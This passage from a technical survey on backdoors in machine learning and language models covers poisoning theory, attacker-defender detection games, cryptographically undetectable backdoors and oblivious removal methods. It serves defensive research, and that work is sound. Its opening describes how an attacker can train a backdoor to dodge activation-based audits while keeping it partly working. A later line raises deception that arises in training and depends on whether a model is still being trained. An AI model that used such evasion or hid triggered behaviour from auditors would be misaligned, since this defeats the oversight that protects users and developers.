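An attacker could also train a model to ignore near misses. The activation-matching researchers did this for the four backdoors they made, using training data with about as many near misses, each paired with an ordinary reply, as real triggers. The near misses still had unusual activations, though for two of the backdoors they were less than one standard deviation above normal. The training itself may have caused part of this effect, since it changed how the model handled those prompts. That probably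 doesn't explain the result for the sleeper agent, because its other training examples seem to have been general requests.

The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty on activations that differed from the clean model's, on both near misses and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked on every trigger and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups. The strongest penalty moved those prompts down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggers. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide a backdoor this way without sacrificing it. That seems too strong, because the weakest penalty moved the prompts down to 31st place, where an auditor reading the top ten would miss them, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger more than once.

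## What can be proved about detecting a rare trigger

The searches described so far found particular backdoors, and an attacker who knew about them could evade some of the searches. A proof can cover every possible attacker, but only under stated assumptions about the model, its inputs and the defender. Most of this theory is about yes-or-no classifiers, which are far simpler than language models.

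### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked what makes a backdoor possible. In their example, an attacker adds a small mark to some spam emails, labels them "not spam" and puts them in a spam filter's training data. The attack succeeds if the trained filter still sorts ordinary email correctly but lets marked spam through. This is possible only if the class of filters that training can produce includes one that does both.

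Memorisation capacity measures how much room a class of classifiers has for arbitrary behaviour on inputs that ordinary data never contain. It is the largest number of separate groups of such inputs whose labels can be set in every possible combination without changing the correct classifier's answers on ordinary data. For a capacity of three, the class must contain eight classifiers, one for each combination of labels, that all classify ordinary inputs correctly.

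Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity, counted over the inputs that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce, is at least 1, and that no attack can succeed if it is 0. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k triggers at once and choose a label for each. They assume that training finds a classifier that fits every example, including the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples required does not depend on the amount of clean data. This is consistent with the near-constant number of documents Souly and colleagues needed, although the theorem does not cover language models.

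A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers according to the score's sign. Suppose it takes three numbers, the third is always 0 in ordinary data, and the correct weights are (1, 0, 0). The weights (1, 0, −10) give the same answers on all ordinary data. The input (2, 5, 0) scores 2 with either set of weights. If a trigger adds 1 to the third number, the score under the second set falls to −8 and the answer flips. The trigger makes the answer negative for any input whose ordinary score is below 10.

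More generally, if ordinary inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace, d − s perpendicular directions remain, and each can have its own trigger and weight, so the capacity is at least d − s. If the activations in our layer of 8,192 numbers lay entirely within 200 dimensions, a linear classifier applied to them would have a capacity of at least 7,992. When d is large enough compared with s, a random direction is very likely to work, so the attacker does not need to know which dimensions are unused.

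The capacity of this classifier also cannot exceed 8,192, far below the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the layer, so a single linear reading cannot label all those directions independently. Many more triggers could still share one label, for example if they all raised the same unused number.

The linear classifier's capacity is 0 if ordinary inputs fill a solid convex region, with some probability around every point, because tilting its boundary changes the answer on some of those inputs. Guda found that the variance of real activations is very uneven, and they probably lie between these cases. Seddik and Seddik also warn that audits based on linear analysis can underestimate the vulnerability of a network that learns its own features.

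Poisoning can be detected even when a network has spare capacity. Manoj and Blum show that a defender who knows all the possible triggers can check for poisoning by trying to train a classifier that resists them. If the data contain enough poisoned examples, no classifier can both resist the triggers and fit the data, so a high training error is a sign of poisoning. In their tests on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poisoned images. An auditor of a language model does not know all the possible triggers, and a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would hardly change the training error.

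### A game between attacker and defender

Memorisation capacity requires the backdoored classifier to be correct on essentially all ordinary data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu, instead allows the backdoor to change a small fraction ε of answers, and asks how small ε must be for a defender to recognise the trigger. The attacker may alter the function in any way, not just through training data. The game has four steps:

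1. The attacker chooses a clean function from a given class and the distribution from which inputs are drawn.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but it can differ from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can study the function in full and run it on more random inputs, and must then accept or reject the input.

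A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The defender does not have to find the trigger, so the game fits a monitor that checks inputs as they arrive but is a poor fit for an audit before release. The researchers chose this game partly because others had already shown that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender has only the model.

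Detection depends on choosing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the clean function. Consider functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could choose a clean function that answers 1 on the trigger, and a backdoored function that answers 0 on the trigger and 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with a second random input. The two cases would look identical, so no strategy could beat guessing.

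### How rare is rare enough?

The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and each function outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Moving the threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher 0, so the VC dimension is 1. If each function instead outputs 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, the functions can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points 1, 0, 1 in order, so the VC dimension is 2. Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension.

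For a class of VC dimension d, and a defender with unlimited computing power, the researchers prove that

1 − 15dε ≤ best guaranteed chance of winning ≤ 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

If either expression falls below ½, it is replaced by ½, because the defender can always achieve ½ by guessing. The table gives the range for a class with d = 1,000.

| Largest fraction of answers changed (ε) | Defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
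|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The defender relearns the function from a small sample. At ε = 1 in a million, the defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the answers to predict its output on the input being checked. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including any input that the backdoor changed. If it includes none, the prediction depends only on the clean function's behaviour and is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on a random input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's actual output.

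The attacker's best case is a class of functions that works like a lookup table. If a function in the class can give any combination of answers on 1,000 inputs, then 999 of those answers provide no information about whether the remaining one has been changed, so a defender who sees only the altered table can do no better than guess.

Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game because the defender already has the suspicious input, and a rare change barely affects the evidence about how the function normally behaves. They were harder to detect for the auditors in earlier sections, who first had to come across the trigger.

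The lowest of the earlier memory estimates, 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, gives a rough sense of scale. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could label about 55 billion inputs arbitrarily. If its VC dimension were that large, a backdoor that changed one answer in 100 million would be far too common for the theorem to help, and in the worst case even a defender with unlimited computing power could only guess. The theorem could guarantee that the defender was right 95% of the time only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one answer in 16 trillion.

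A password could meet that condition. If inputs were random strings of twelve letters, a backdoor that responded to only one of them would change about one answer in 95 million billion. But with this method, the defender would have to train a new model on roughly three trillion examples for each vote, and the proof requires hundreds of votes. In the worst case, the clean model also behaves like an enormous lookup table. Real models have much more structure, so a defender might do far better than the theorem guarantees.

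### When computing power is limited

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable only if it has a detection strategy that runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/δ. The backdoor must also be rarer than some fixed polynomial threshold, since even a defender with unlimited computation can fail against common backdoors.

Efficiently learnable classes meet this condition. In the standard definition, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, an algorithm receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, produce a function that is wrong on only a small share of new inputs. It must do so in polynomial time for every distribution of inputs. A defender can replace the exponential algorithm with such an algorithm and keep the rest of the strategy, including the vote.

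Defence can also be possible when no efficient algorithm can learn the functions being defended. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* gives the example of a large collection of random functions. Any two of them usually disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first, and the defender wins by accepting every input.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. The defender follows the input's path to a leaf and rejects the input if that path checks 17 or more different bits. Each such leaf receives fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs, so a clean tree sends at most 1% of inputs to these leaves combined.

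A backdoor in a decision tree is hard to hide from this check. If an input reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the clean and the backdoored tree, the backdoor changes its answer too. If the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in ten billion, such inputs must be at least that rare, so the trigger's path must be long in at least one of the trees. The path in the clean tree is usually short, so the long path is usually in the backdoored tree. The defender therefore wins at least 99% of the time after evaluating the tree only once.

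The researchers call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer instead of relearning the function. It resembles what interpretability researchers hope to do with neural networks. But the same paper describes a logical formula, constructed by Thomas Read, that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, although every combination of signals entering each of its gates is common on random inputs. A defender who checked each gate separately for unusual activity would see nothing wrong. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition, so a defender using a mechanistic defence may need to choose the description of the network carefully.

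If certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient strategy for a class as general as all polynomial-size circuits can detect a trigger noticeably better than guessing. The paper leaves open whether much shallower circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input, are efficiently defendable.

### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some simple models can contain backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with access to the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proved the same for standard image classifiers. An audit that finds nothing therefore can't rule out every backdoor that a skilled attacker might have planted.

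These results concern someone who deliberately hides a secret. They do not show that concepts learned in ordinary training are hard to detect, because ordinary training involves no such secret and does not reward a network for looking like a clean one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* considers it unlikely that training alone would produce cryptographic obfuscation, but much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to reverse-engineer. Its developers would at least have the training data and training history, which might reveal what the weights alone do not.

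Relearning is also a less reassuring defence against deception that nobody planted. If ordinary learning produced the deception, learning from the same kind of data could produce it again. A mechanistic defence might avoid this problem by detecting the computation that determines whether the model is still in training.

Many attackers can change only the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted purely through the labels of poisoned examples can't have cryptographic protection. If training teaches the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. So the attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

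Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93%. Kaneko chose a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, to be very hard to learn. Under that rule, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples, but the backdoor did not work on new ones.

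The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, but getting them is the main difficulty when a trigger is rare. In this experiment, half of all the lists were triggers. An auditor looking for one secret password would have solved the problem as soon as they found one positive example.

In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method to find examples for backdoors that required several strings to appear together, and gave the search the exact phrase that the backdoor produced. As the number of strings increased, the effort of finding examples grew faster than the effort of learning from them. With one or two strings, learning the rule from these examples took no more data than learning it from perfect labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as much. With ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

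### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method develops an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4 without asking for it directly, we can pick a random number such as 9, ask the program for 3 + 9 and 4 − 9, and then ask it to add the two answers. The correct results are 2, 5 and 7. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even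 if the program is wrong about 3 + 4 itself.

The same approach works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true quantity is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the true function is 2x + 1, but an attacker has changed the model's answer at x = 5 to −100. The model's answers at 1 and 3 are 3 and 7, and extending the line through them gives 11 at 5, which is correct. When each input consists of many numbers, the defender picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the chosen input, extends each line to that input and takes the median of the results. Taken alone, each point must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of inputs. The attacker therefore can't defeat the method by corrupting the region around the chosen input, which would work if the defender averaged the model's answers nearby.

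Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that their defence's output will be close to that of a "canonical" clean model, defined without reference to the suspect model, on every input, including one the attacker has chosen. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The guarantee also relies on the unverified assumption that the true answers have the right mathematical form and that the attacker does not control them.

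The table shows what the method requires for inputs of n numbers. The first two rows are for predictions on a single input, and the third is for producing an entire clean model.

| Form of the true answers | Cost to the defender | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | A number of queries that doesn't grow with n, and no labelled examples | Errors can grow about 20n-fold |
| Nearly a polynomial of degree k | Queries in proportion to k, and no labelled examples | Errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ or more |
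| Yes-or-no rules that a decision tree of depth log n can express | Polynomial time, plus labelled examples | The suspect model must be wrong on no more than about 1/n² of inputs |

For a linear function of 8,192 numbers, the first guarantee requires the suspect model's usual error to be about 164,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. A more elaborate version reduces this growth and prevents the attacker from shifting the average prediction, but it needs labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true answers is harmless. The third row offers a real time saving over training a new model, because the best known general method for learning such rules from random examples takes time on the order of n^(log n).

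In the game described earlier, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, but the trigger is chosen at random. Goldwasser and colleagues defend against an attacker who picks the trigger but doesn't control the distribution or the true answers. Their defender needs only the suspect model's outputs, so hiding a backdoor in the weights doesn't help the attacker.

None of these guarantees applies to a language model. Nobody knows how to replace a question about tax law with random, unrelated questions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work in practice. Choudhary and colleagues also call for more work on neutralising backdoors without identifying them. They tried fine-tuning their image classifiers, a common way to attempt this, and found that it weakened the attack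 only in some cases.

Even if a similar method existed for language models, it might remove useful knowledge too. These methods replace a model's answer on one input with the answer implied by its behaviour on other inputs. Neither a correct but isolated fact, such as the name of a small coffee shop, nor the response to a secret password can be worked out from the rest of the model's behaviour. A defender would need some other way to tell them apart to keep the fact and remove the backdoor.
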